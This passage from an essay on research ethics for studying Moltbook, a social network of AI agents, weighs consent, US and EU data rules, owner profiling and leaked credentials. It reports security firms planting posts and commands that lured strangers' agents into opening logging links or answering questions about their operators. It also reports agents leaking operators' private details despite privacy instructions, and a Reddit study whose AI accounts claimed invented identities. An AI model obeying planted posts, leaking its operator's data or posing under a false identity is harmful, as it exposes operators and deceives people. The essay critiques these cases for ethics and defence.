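2. Would the study fail if the researchers used only their own agents, or agents whose operators had agreed?
3. Is the added risk to each person no greater than the risk they already run in normal use?
4. Would most of the people affected probably agree if they understood the study?
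5. Can the researchers stop the study quickly and put right any harm?

A study should go ahead without consent only if the answer to all five questions is yes and someone who understands agents and has no stake in the results has checked the answers. The people affected include anyone whose details appear in the posts. When the study is about abuse of the platform, the fourth question should leave out the abusers, because counting them would let them block the study, as a consent requirement would.

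Suppose a team wants to know how the number of comments on Moltbook changes from day to day. It downloads public posts at a rate the site can easily handle, keeps only the time of each comment and publishes daily totals. This study passes because the totals can answer the question if the team collects nearly all the comments, and the team couldn't get those totals from a group of volunteers. Hardly any operator would have a reason to object, and the team can delete its data if something goes wrong.

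If the team instead publishes every post with the agent's name and the operator's X handle, the third and fifth questions become much harder. The data may expose an operator who had deleted an embarrassing post, and the team can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The team could reduce the risk by removing the handles, giving the full text only to researchers who agree to protect it, and letting operators have their agents' posts removed.

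A team that posts hidden instructions to see which agents obey them would usually fail the third question, because it can't know what tools those agents have.

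## Operators as research subjects, and their personal data

Under US research rules and European data protection law, whom a text is about matters more than who wrote it. If an agent's post mentions that its operator has lost a job, the post is about the operator, just as a discharge letter written by a hospital's software is about the patient. Several Moltbook papers nonetheless deal with consent by pointing out that software wrote the posts.

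### The US test

US ethics boards apply a federal policy known as the Common Rule. It covers research that federal agencies carry out or pay for, and many universities apply it more widely. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses or studies it
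- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information

Interviewing an operator meets the first condition, but downloading posts doesn't, because the researcher doesn't interact with the operator. Passive collection therefore has to be judged by the second condition.

Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out. A federal procurement rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, describes two kinds of private information. The first is information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. The second is information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public, such as a medical record.

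Most Moltbook posts aren't private, since operators put their agents on a site that invites people to watch. But suppose an operator tells an agent about an illness so the agent can book appointments, and the agent then posts about it. The operator gave the information for a specific purpose and didn't expect it to become public. An ethics board could reasonably treat it as private even though anyone can now read it.

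The study might still be exempt. Section 46.104 of the Common Rule exempts secondary research, which reuses information that exists for some other reason, if the identifiable private information is publicly available. It also exempts secondary research if the researchers record nothing that readily identifies the subjects, don't contact them and don't try to re-identify them.

A US team that only reads Moltbook will therefore rarely need consent, whether its study has no human subjects or is exempt. The difference still matters because many universities require someone outside the project to confirm an exemption, while researchers who decide that they have no human subjects often consult no one else. Researchers who claim an exemption also accept that their study is about people.

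If a study does need full review, the board can waive consent. The four conditions in the Menlo Report come from an older version of the Common Rule. The current version adds a fifth. If a study uses identifiable private information, it must be impracticable to do the research without that information in identifiable form. Many Moltbook studies would have difficulty meeting this condition. Researchers may need to know that two agents have the same owner, but they rarely need to know who the owner is, and a random code in place of the X handle would be enough.

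### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than the Common Rule. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and an X handle counts if someone could reasonably use it to work out who the person is. Personal data remains protected after it is published. A European team that downloads a table of owners' handles is therefore processing personal data, even if a US board would find that the study has no human subjects.

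The GDPR doesn't always require consent to use personal data. A public university can often rely on its task of doing research in the public interest, and other organisations can rely on a legitimate interest if the operators' rights don't outweigh it. Researchers may also reuse data collected for another purpose, and may refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research. But they must collect no more than they need and replace names with codes wherever the research allows.

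Researchers who get personal data from somewhere other than the person must also normally tell that person within a month who they are, what data they hold and why. They don't have to if this would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the same information. Writing to tens of thousands of operators on X might well take disproportionate effort, but researchers could easily put up a web page that explains the study and how to object to it.

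Stricter rules apply to data about health, political opinions, religion and a few other subjects. Researchers may use such data if the person it describes has clearly made it public. An operator who tweets about their own illness has done this. If only the operator's agent has posted about the illness, the operator probably hasn't made it public, and the researchers would need another legal ground, such as a national law that permits research on health data.

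| What the researchers do | Likely result under the Common Rule | Likely result under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Count comments per day and keep no text or names | No human subject | Little or no personal data |
| Archive posts with the owners' X handles | No human subject, or exempt | Personal data |
| Sort owners' X accounts by number of followers | No human subject, or exempt | Personal data |
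| Score owners' politics from their tweets | No human subject, or exempt | Sensitive data under the stricter rules |
| Quote an agent's post about its operator's illness | Arguably a human subject, but probably exempt | Sensitive data that the operator probably didn't make public |
| Interview operators | Human subjects | Personal data |

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, which compared agents with their owners, used the fourth of these practices. Its researchers had a Google model read each owner's tweets and score the owner's politics from −1 (left) to +1 (right). That part of the study is research on people. The researchers work at US universities, but the GDPR can apply to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

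### What the archive withholds and what it publishes

Gautam and colleagues, who run the Moltbook Observatory Archive, work in Norway, which isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. In their ethics statement, they argue that autonomous agents generated all the content, so the collection "does not involve human subjects" and needed no approval from an ethics board. They acknowledge that operators "may not have explicitly anticipated or consented to" the archiving, but say that anyone could already read the posts.

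This is a reasonable defence under the Common Rule, but it isn't enough under the GDPR, because posts about operators are personal data even when they are public. The statement doesn't mention the GDPR.

The archive's treatment of operators is also inconsistent. Gautam and colleagues withhold the list of who follows whom to prevent people from working out which agents share an operator, but their table of agents has a column called "owner_x_handle", which shows exactly that and also names the operator's account. Withholding the follow list therefore deprives researchers of a useful network and does little to protect any operator whose handle is in the table. Replacing each handle with a random code would be better, and would still show which agents share an operator.

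The handles also make the archive's other labels riskier. Its software gives agents a risk score out of 100 and classifies 38,029 of them as high-risk, using cut-offs that Gautam and colleagues chose by looking at the spread of scores. An agent can get up to 15 points for repeating itself, 12 for promoting cryptocurrency and 10 for posting in only one community. An agent that posts a daily token report under the same title could reach 37, above the high-risk cut-off of 35, without attacking anyone. Anyone who matches the scores to the handles can list the X accounts of operators whose agents are labelled high-risk.

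Other researchers have assumed that posts without human authors contain no personal data. Manik and Wang, who used an early version of the archive, write that "No personal data is collected". That is wrong for the April release, which has the handle column, and doubtful for any version that contains the full text of posts. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of agents' social behaviour, makes a similar claim about its own data, then acknowledges that many agents are linked to their owners' X accounts. Its researchers chose not to analyse or report any information that identified owners, which is sounder than their argument that human-subject protections "do not directly apply".

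### Li's profiles of owners

Li went further and classified the owners themselves. From the ownership details attached to agents, Li identified 18,651 X accounts and sorted them by number of followers and the form of their handle:

| Li's category | Rule | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burner | No followers | 5,765 | 30.9% |
| Auto-generated | Five letters followed by eight digits | 1,247 | 6.7% |
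| Low profile | 1 to 9 followers | 3,827 | 20.5% |
| Moderate | 10 to 99 followers | 4,276 | 22.9% |
| Established | 100 to 999 followers | 2,489 | 13.3% |
| High profile | 1,000 or more followers | 1,047 | 5.6% |

There are innocent explanations for the first two labels, which suggest deception. Moltbook required an X post to claim an agent, so someone who didn't use X would have had to open an account and might never have gained a follower. X has also given new users handles that end in a string of digits. As with the mislabelled "bots" on Twitter, a rule that flags sparse accounts mostly finds people who don't post much.

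Li states that the study collected "no human user data beyond publicly available Twitter profile information". That exception covers 18,651 accounts, most of which presumably belong to people. The published category totals identify nobody, and Li couldn't have known beforehand that the profiles would be almost unrelated to posting times. Still, Li could have recorded only each account's category and discarded the handle.

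Li works in Beijing, so the Common Rule probably doesn't apply. The GDPR would apply only if this profiling counts as monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. A researcher doing the same work in Oslo would have had to identify a legal basis and either inform the owners or justify not doing so.

### One premise behind two claims

Researchers use the premise that no humans post on Moltbook to argue both that the posts are evidence of how agents behave and that their studies involve no human subjects. Evidence that humans steer the agents weakens both claims.

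Gautam and colleagues make the link explicit in the archive paper. They write that agents generated all the content and that human visitors could observe Moltbook but not post, and they begin the next sentence with "Accordingly". But *When Agents Talk* argues that operators' configuration files determine what agents believe, how they write and which topics they take up. If that is even partly right, a collection of Moltbook posts includes operators' opinions.

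This problem is most serious for Li's paper, which mainly argues that people were behind Moltbook's most famous posts and influenced 54.8% of the frequent posters. Its data statement nevertheless describes everything it analysed as "publicly posted by AI agents". Stronger evidence of human influence would make that description less convincing. If the timing method is as unreliable as it appears, the description is easier to defend, but the paper's main argument is weaker.

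*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* tests whether direct human control could explain the link it found between an agent resembling its owner and revealing the owner's details. The link barely changed when the researchers removed 942 agents (8.8%) that people might have been controlling directly, or when they used a broader rule that removed 2,142 (20.1%). This is useful evidence that direct control doesn't explain the link, though the researchers, like Li, had no agents known to be autonomous or human-controlled on which to test their rules.

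Steering matters more to the claim about agent behaviour than to the claim about human subjects. The first depends on who or what produced the text, so every post an operator dictated counts against it. The second depends mainly on whom the text is about. An agent that has run for months without instruction can still post its operator's job and home town, so the study could be about people even if no operator steered an agent.

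An operator might dictate to an agent an essay on quantum computing that contains nothing private. The essay would be useless as evidence of what agents choose to write, but quoting it would do the operator little harm. Researchers who want to protect operators should look for personal details in the posts, which is easier than working out who wrote them.

### What operators could expect

Gautam and colleagues reply that the posts were already public. That argument doesn't depend on whether an agent or its operator wrote the posts, so evidence that operators steered their agents doesn't affect it. Its strength depends on what data the researchers use.

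Operators knew that strangers would read what their agents wrote, so they have little reason to object if a researcher counts those posts or studies how agents argue about philosophy.

Operators often didn't choose to publish what their agents wrote about them. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, a language model searched 44,588 posts for personal details about operators that weren't in the agents' public profiles. It flagged with high confidence 6,220 posts (14.0%), written by 3,685 of the 10,659 agents. About three-quarters of these posts revealed something about the operator's work, 27.2% mentioned a location, 12.2% included financial details, and 2.4% included health details.

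The true share may be higher than 14.0%, which counts only high-confidence flags. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 12.0% of the high-confidence flags were wrong, but most of the medium-confidence flags were correct, and 1.7% of the posts marked as containing no personal details did contain some. Applying these error rates to all three groups gives about 8,000 posts, or 18%. The hand checks couldn't establish whether the details were true, and agents may have invented some of them.

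It is hard to tell how many operators minded their agents' posts. The researchers classify 47.4% of the flagged posts as negative or mocking, and argue that operators are unlikely to have asked for such posts. But a post can be negative because the agent is complaining about a software bug, so the classification is weak evidence of the agent's attitude to its operator. Some operators may have been happy for their agents to talk about their work.

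Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents and owners had only 1.9% of their topics in common. This seems to conflict with *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, but the resemblance reported there was also weak. Its strongest correlation, for the use of capital letters, was only 0.174, so an agent's style is very weak evidence about any one owner. An agent can still reveal where its owner works without sounding like them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 71.1% of the owners' accounts had a default picture and no biography, so many handles won't lead easily to a named person, but the 1,047 accounts with at least 1,000 followers probably include many that will.

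In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built a simulated version of Moltbook to test whether operators could prevent such disclosures by telling their agents to be discreet. They gave 2,533 agents invented owners, each with about 97 private facts, and let the agents post for 25 simulated days. They then put individual agents with a separate set of invented owners into copies of the site and added posts meant to encourage disclosure.

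OpenAI's models violated privacy at a rate of 45.3%, compared with 19.95% in an earlier test that used single exchanges. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the rate, but it stayed above 37.8%. The added posts may have made these rates higher than they would be on Moltbook, and the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5, which is now old. Even so, an operator who told an agent in early 2026 to keep information private could reasonably have expected it to obey, and the agent could easily have leaked the information anyway.

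Researchers can therefore justify reading and counting the posts on the grounds that they were public, but this does little to justify republishing a detail that an agent leaked. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* prints some disclosures word for word with the usernames removed, but a reader can often find the source of an exact quotation by searching for it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where agents pay people to do tasks, took more care. It paraphrased the titles of job adverts in the main text, kept exact quotations for an appendix, and removed passwords, contact handles and wallet addresses. Its researchers had no university affiliation, and so no ethics board, but took these precautions anyway.

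### The Moltbook Files

Among the public copies of Moltbook, the one that goes furthest to protect operators is the Moltbook Files. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, describe this collection of 232,497 posts and 2,202,950 comments from the site's first 12 days. Before releasing it, they put every title, post and comment through three steps:

1. They tidied the text and removed spam, slurs and extremely long entries.
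2. They labelled the language of each text.
3. They ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds personal details, and replaced each match with a label for its type.

They also added their own search patterns for passwords, API keys and seed phrases. An API key lets a program use a paid service, such as a language model, at the account holder's expense. A seed phrase is a list of words that gives full control of a cryptocurrency wallet.

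The tool found something to mask in 12,435 of 2,663,967 text fields, or 0.47%. It made 13,373 replacements:

| Type of detail | Replacements |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet addresses | 7,203 |
| Phone numbers | 3,240 |
| Email addresses | 2,176 |
| US social security numbers | 541 |
| Passwords | 140 |
| API keys | 48 |
| US taxpayer numbers | 14 |
| Seed phrases | 7 |
| Credit card numbers | 2 |
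| Bank account numbers | 2 |

These are pattern matches, and nobody has confirmed how many are real. More than half are wallet addresses, many of which agents probably posted to collect payments. But the API key pattern matches only keys that begin the way OpenAI's do, so it misses Amazon's and many others.

The tool also doesn't search for the personal details that agents reveal most often, which is the main reason its figure of 0.47% is so low. Brach and colleagues write that their process removes names, but the searches listed in their appendix don't cover names, workplaces or towns. A post reading "My human Anna is a nurse in Leeds" would pass through unchanged. Even if all 12,435 masked fields were in different posts, only 5.3% of posts would contain one, well below the 14.0% that *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found to contain personal details in a sample from the first week.

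Brach and colleagues kept agents' names, author IDs and post IDs so that other researchers could follow conversations. They didn't try to identify owners, they discourage others from doing so, and they warn that the data is "privacy-reduced but not guaranteed anonymous". The warning is accurate, because someone could use the remaining identifiers to find the same posts in an unmasked copy.

Brach and colleagues compare their dataset, the Moltbook Files, with five others and report that it is the only one with systematic masking. The Observatory Archive and a crawl by De Marzo and Garcia contain the posts as captured. A third dataset, of about 44,000 labelled posts, removes only the posters' handles. MoltNet and MoltGraph contain material derived from the posts, such as networks of agents, instead of a full archive. Masking in the Moltbook Files can't protect an operator whose details are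 in the other datasets.

The Moltbook Files also have a takedown process, which is unusual and worth copying. Anyone can submit a form, and Brach and colleagues promise to acknowledge it within 24 hours and act within 30 days. They apply each removal to the next version of the dataset and record it in a public log. But operators can't use the form unless they know the dataset exists, and people who have downloaded it keep their copies. Brach and colleagues also released language models they had trained on the posts, and removing a post from the dataset doesn't change those models.

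### Warning the owners of leaked keys

Brach and colleagues don't report warning anyone whose credentials they found. The owner of a working API key may not know that it has been exposed. Once warned, the owner can cancel it in a minute, but until then anyone else who finds it can run up a large bill.

Notifying victims was a huge task for the Torpig researchers, but here there were only 195 passwords, API keys and seed phrases. Checking them by hand would take a day or two. Some would turn out to be examples or jokes, but warning someone unnecessarily would do little harm.

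Researchers shouldn't test whether an exposed credential works, because that would mean using someone else's account without permission. They also shouldn't reply to the Moltbook post containing it, because a warning would draw attention to the credential. If it is an API key, it is safest to report it to the company that issued it, which can cancel the key and contact the customer without telling the researchers who the customer is. The company that runs the platform can remove the post. Nobody can cancel a seed phrase, so someone has to tell its owner directly, and the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

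Warning an operator doesn't by itself make them a human subject, because the researcher isn't contacting them to obtain information for the study. But it could conflict with the Common Rule exemption that applies only if researchers don't contact subjects. A team relying on that exemption should ask its ethics board first or have the service provider send the warning.

Researchers should send the warnings before they publish the paper. Thieves can learn where to look from a paper reporting that Moltbook posts contain passwords, and masking the passwords in one dataset doesn't stop them from searching the others.

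### Tracing an agent to its owner

Finding an agent's owner is usually easy on Moltbook. On 2 February, 17,745 of the 20,894 agents that had posted (84.9%) were linked to an X account. It is much harder elsewhere, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains. The victim of a harmful agent can see what it does but not which account pays for its language model. The model's provider has records of the account but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm.

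Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator place a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, then ask the company to search its records for that signal. They tested this on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and isolated servers, so they didn't trace any strangers.

Their safeguards are more relevant to Moltbook than their technique. Only authorised parties could make a request, and the company would log and review each one before acting. The investigator wouldn't see unrelated sessions. Stronger evidence would be required when a false match would have worse consequences. A researcher who clicks on a Moltbook profile and writes down the owner's handle does the same kind of tracing with none of these checks.

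False matches are possible on Moltbook too. Until 1 February, outsiders could change anything in the site's database, so an ownership record from before then could be wrong. An X account can also belong to a company, or to someone who claimed an agent that another person runs. These errors hardly affect totals, but they could lead a researcher to accuse the wrong person.

Researchers therefore need a specific reason to trace an owner, and curiosity about who is behind an odd post isn't enough. Good reasons include warning the owner about a leaked password and inviting them to take part in a study, as Lai and colleagues did.

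### Using figures from the exposed database

Li and many others repeat Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz got that number from Moltbook's exposed database without the owners' consent. Citing it does the owners no further harm, because a total identifies nobody and Wiz had already published it. Citing it also doesn't reward a theft, because Wiz reported the flaw and helped Moltbook fix it.

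Accuracy is a bigger concern, because Wiz's figure dates from a time when outsiders could write to the database, and nobody can now check it. Researchers also need the figure less than they did. Li's own count of 18,651 owner accounts is similar in size and covers a slightly longer period, and it comes from ownership details attached to agents. Researchers should prefer a public source when one can answer the question, and should explain where Wiz's figure came from if they cite it.

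Using the individual records is harder to justify, because the database also held private conversations between agents, which may include things operators told their agents in confidence. If a copy appeared online, a researcher might argue that the conversations were now "publicly available" and therefore exempt under the Common Rule. The researcher would then be using one breach of people's privacy to justify another. Researchers can instead study agents' private conversations by running some agents themselves or asking operators to share their agents' messages.

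## Experiments on other people's running agents

An archive of Moltbook posts can't show whether an agent carried out an instruction or only wrote about it, and it leaves out agents that read the site without posting. In early 2026, researchers at two security companies tried to fill these gaps by posting on Moltbook themselves. Other people's agents read and answered the posts, and neither company reports asking the operators first.

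### Zenity's campaign on Moltbook

The larger study is Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*, the researchers were Stav Cohen and Joao Donato. They wanted to know how many agents were active on Moltbook, where they were running and whether a stranger could get them to act.

The researchers first published a handwritten post on Moltbook, then a modified version. They then tried other posts on their own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models. These agents read copies of Moltbook's feed in which the researchers had replaced one post with a test post. The agents largely ignored crude prompt injection and skipped or voted down anything that looked like spam. Posts that read like ordinary contributions did better.

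The researchers then ran their main campaign on Moltbook. They posted from several accounts, which may have broken the site's rules. Each post linked to a page that logged the visitor's IP address but did nothing harmful. In less than a week, the page had more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had 468 of the addresses, Germany 72 and the United Kingdom 33. Zenity put the locations on a public world map.

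Zenity doesn't mention an ethics review, any notice to operators before or after the campaign, or a way to have an address removed from the map. The Common Rule doesn't normally apply to a company that pays for its own research, so Zenity may not have needed a review.

The campaign produced evidence that passive collection can't. Zenity's server log recorded an action and could detect agents that had never posted.

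### From addresses to agents

Zenity calls its figure a lower bound on the number of active agents, because each post stayed near the top of the feed for only five to ten minutes and many agents would have missed it. But the figure is a count of addresses in the log. Several agents can share one address, one agent can use several addresses, and some addresses can belong to no agent at all.

| What happens | Effect on the count of agents |
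|---|---|
| An agent never sees the post, or sees it and ignores the link | Too low |
| Several agents share a home or office connection | Too low |
| An agent's internet provider gives it a new address during the week | Too high |
| A person, or a crawler that follows links, opens the page | Too high |

Because of the last two rows, the figure may not be a lower bound. When researchers took over the Torpig botnet, counting IP addresses would have overstated the number of infected computers almost sevenfold. At that ratio, 1,000 addresses would represent about 150 agents. The error here was probably smaller, since the campaign was shorter and many agents run on rented servers with fixed addresses. Zenity says the map includes only agents but doesn't explain how it recognised them. It also gives the number as "over 1,000 unique agents" in one place and "hundreds" in another.

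Even a sound lower bound couldn't support Zenity's conclusion that Moltbook is a relatively small network, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large the true number is. Zerhoudi and colleagues' count of agents that had written a post by 9 March is over a hundred times Zenity's figure.

### Opening a link and obeying a stranger

The campaign shows that some agents act on strangers' posts, but we can't tell what share of those who saw the links opened one, because nobody knows how many agents saw them. The share would be about half if 2,000 agents saw the links and about 1% if 100,000 did.

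Opening a link is also a weak form of obedience. Zenity describes the agents as manipulated and compares them to a botnet, but an agent reading a forum may open links to find out what is there, as a person would. The visit matters for security because a malicious page could contain further instructions. However, it is unknown how many agents would have followed them, and Zenity's own agents had mostly ignored blunt commands.

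The researchers also upvoted their own posts to make them look credible. One example had 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the team's accounts. The campaign therefore tested how agents respond to posts with arranged support. Upvoting a random half of the posts would have shown how much difference this support made. Timing may have mattered too. The first handwritten post got five upvotes, several comments and some visits, while the modified version got no votes or comments.

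Zenity reports that other agents began to republish variations of its posts, links to three examples, and concludes that "influence propagates". *Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for this kind of spread in Moltbook posts up to 18 March. After setting aside a large spam campaign, its researchers searched 0.7 million posts for language such as requests to repost a message or rewrite a persona file, and found about 2,000 matching posts by about 400 authors. Some clusters looked like ideas passing from agent to agent, but in each case one or a few agents had written most of the posts, and new ones stopped soon after those agents stopped posting. The researchers call this analysis rough, and a keyword search can miss reworded copies, but it is still better evidence about spread than Zenity's three examples.

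### Asking agents about their operators

The second company, Tenable, had a researcher pose as an agent. According to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, the researcher registered a few accounts, posted through a small program and repeatedly invited agents to an interview. Two of the four questions were about details of the agent's human, such as their favourite colour.

Many of the replies were spam, but some agents answered. A few gave their humans' names, and one answer mentioned cameras in a chicken coop. The researcher also asked for simple information about the agents' computers and posted a command for them to run. These attempts had "minimal success" but yielded some information.

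Tenable acknowledges that there is no easy way to tell agents from people posing as agents. Nobody checked the answers, and an agent can invent a hobby for its operator. The study shows that some accounts will give personal details to a stranger who asks, but not how often they do or how many of the details are true.

The details were minor, but the way the researcher got them is a problem. Passive collection gathers details that agents have already published. Here the agents disclosed them because the researcher asked, and did so on a public site where anyone could copy the answers. An ethics board could reasonably treat the questions as research on the operators, since the answers are about them. Tenable also published screenshots of answers and thanked one agent by its username, at a time when most active agents' profiles led to the owner's X account. Its write-up doesn't mention an ethics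 review. Questions about the agents' favourite communities would have tested their willingness to talk without involving their operators.

### Research posts in other people's data

Anyone who downloaded Moltbook's posts during these studies also downloaded the researchers' posts. The dataset in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) runs from 27 January to 29 March and includes about 92.8% of all posts on the site, so it probably includes most of Zenity's posts.

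A few planted posts among more than two million hardly change the totals, but they can mislead a study of something rare. Zenity's accounts published versions of one idea in different styles and voted for them. To someone looking for spontaneous cooperation, this would look like several agents arriving at the same project and supporting one another. Gautam and colleagues state that autonomous agents generated everything in their archive, but if it includes any of Tenable's interview requests, those came from a person.

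Research may have greatly distorted the number of accounts on Moltbook. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* reports that one security researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. If the researcher actually created that many, those accounts made up a large part of the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed in its first week.

Researchers who experiment only on their own agents can also contaminate other researchers' data. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* put agents on Moltbook for a week and woke each one about 400 times on a fixed schedule. Someone studying posting times could mistake their activity for ordinary agent behavior. Brach and colleagues warn that Moltbook content could enter the web crawls that developers use to train later models, so planted posts may also outlast the platform.

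After an experiment ends, researchers should publish its account names, post IDs and dates so that others can exclude the posts from their data and examine the replies separately. Zenity links to a few of its posts but doesn't give a full list.

### What the campaign cost operators

Each visit used computing time that an operator paid for. If a visit added one model call with 20,000 input tokens, at $3 per million tokens, it would cost six cents, and all 1,600 visits would cost $96. Comments, and posts that agents read but ignored, would add to the total, but the cost to any one operator was probably trivial.

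The logged addresses are a bigger concern. An IP address can be personal data under the GDPR, and 146 of those on the map were in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Spain alone. Some points on the map may mark data centres, but others may mark the neighbourhood where someone lives. The log would also be useful to a thief, because it lists machines that probably run agents that open strangers' links. Zenity doesn't say how long it will keep the log. A table of totals by country would have supported its findings just as well as the map.

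The researchers could see that an agent had visited but not what it did next. It might have saved the link in its memory file, told its operator about a project that didn't exist, or spent hours trying to join. The reposts show that some agents did more than open a page. Testing before the main campaign was a sensible precaution, but the researchers knew the test agents' tools and instructions and didn't know those of strangers' agents.

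Zenity defends the campaign by pointing out that it "stopped at a benign telemetry request" and that an attacker could have done far more harm. The harmless link does count in its favour, because agents on Moltbook encounter links all the time and one more added little risk, much less than a hidden command would have. But the comparison with attackers could excuse almost any experiment, because an attacker could nearly always do something worse. A better defence is that operators may ignore a laboratory demonstration but take notice when agents like theirs respond on a live site.

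That defence would justify a smaller study. A hundred visits would have made the point without a map. The page behind the link could have explained the research, as even the illegal Carna botnet's operator did, and given a contact address.

### Fake friends on Facebook

Researchers had run similar experiments on people. *The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) tested whether automated accounts could befriend strangers on Facebook and collect their data. The researchers ran 102 fake accounts for eight weeks. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen people, and 19.3% accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 54.6% accepted. The rate rose to about 80% among people who had the most friends in common with the fake account.

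In all, the researchers report 3,055 new friends. Those friends gave the accounts a view of another 1,085,785 people, the friends' own contacts.

| Detail | New friends: visible before | Visible after | Friends' contacts: visible before | Visible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 3.5% | 72.4% | 4.5% | 53.8% |
| Email address | 2.4% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Phone number | 0.9% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
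| Current city | 25.4% | 42.9% | 27.8% | 41.6% |

The accounts could now see the birth dates of about half a million more people who had never accepted a request from them.

Boshmaf and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board. They argue that only realistic experiments with minimal risk can show whether such an attack would work. They encrypted and anonymised the data, and deleted it after their analysis. They set up the accounts by hand to avoid paying a company to break CAPTCHAs. In their discussion of ethics, they don't mention telling the users afterwards.

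The argument for realism is fairly strong here, because the study also tested Facebook's own defences, which no laboratory could reproduce. Facebook blocked only 20 of the accounts, all after users had reported them as spam. The data collection is harder to describe as minimal risk. Measuring exposure required recording only whether a birth date was visible, not the date itself.

News reports treated the study mainly as a security warning. Route Fifty's *'Socialbot' fools Facebook, and users give up their info* (2011) presented it as an example of an attack that could become common, and Cluley's *Socialbot Network finds it easy to harvest data from Facebook users* led with the weakness of Facebook's defences.

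### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

A later experiment on Reddit caused an outcry. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that appeared to be human. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of comment with those of human users:

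| Kind of comment | What the model had to work with | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community style | The post, after training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | None | 3% |

Another model made the guesses by reading up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments. This was the most intrusive part of the study, and it made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, at 13% to 25% for personalised comments and 12% to 23% for generic ones.

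The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out those that somebody later deleted. If the three groups were equal in size and none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human baseline, so deletions alone probably don't explain the result.

Invented life stories might explain some of the AI accounts' advantage in persuading people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that AI accounts claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some social, professional or personal identity. Their headline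 figure of two-thirds is less useful because it includes comments that merely refer to a group such as teenagers. The experiment compared a program that could claim any experience with people, most of whom presumably argued from their own, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from better arguments and how much from lying. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that the study had no controls for trolls or for other bots on the forum.

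The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, which means that a person approved the false account of rape.

### Ethics review and the response on Reddit

The university's ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and following Reddit's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers didn't heed these recommendations. In a public statement, available in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the moderators added that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers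 switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The researchers informed the moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised, and the university said the results would not be published.

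The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It also told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible for the experiment because the lead researcher had left the university before it began. If so, the researchers were citing the approval of an institution that no longer supervised them.

One of the forum's moderators told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that they were happy to give researchers data but couldn't accept someone "actively manipulating members". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had also harmed the forum, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part.

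In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets conditions for research without consent that resemble the Menlo Report's. They include low risk, an explanation afterwards, and that no other method can answer the question. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher working in a school needs the school's permission.

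Another method would probably have worked. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited and paid 3,160 people to use a chatbot, and had it secretly argue against some users' views on universal basic income. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The participants had signed up to use the researchers' chatbot, which shows that researchers can hide a study's purpose without hiding the study itself.

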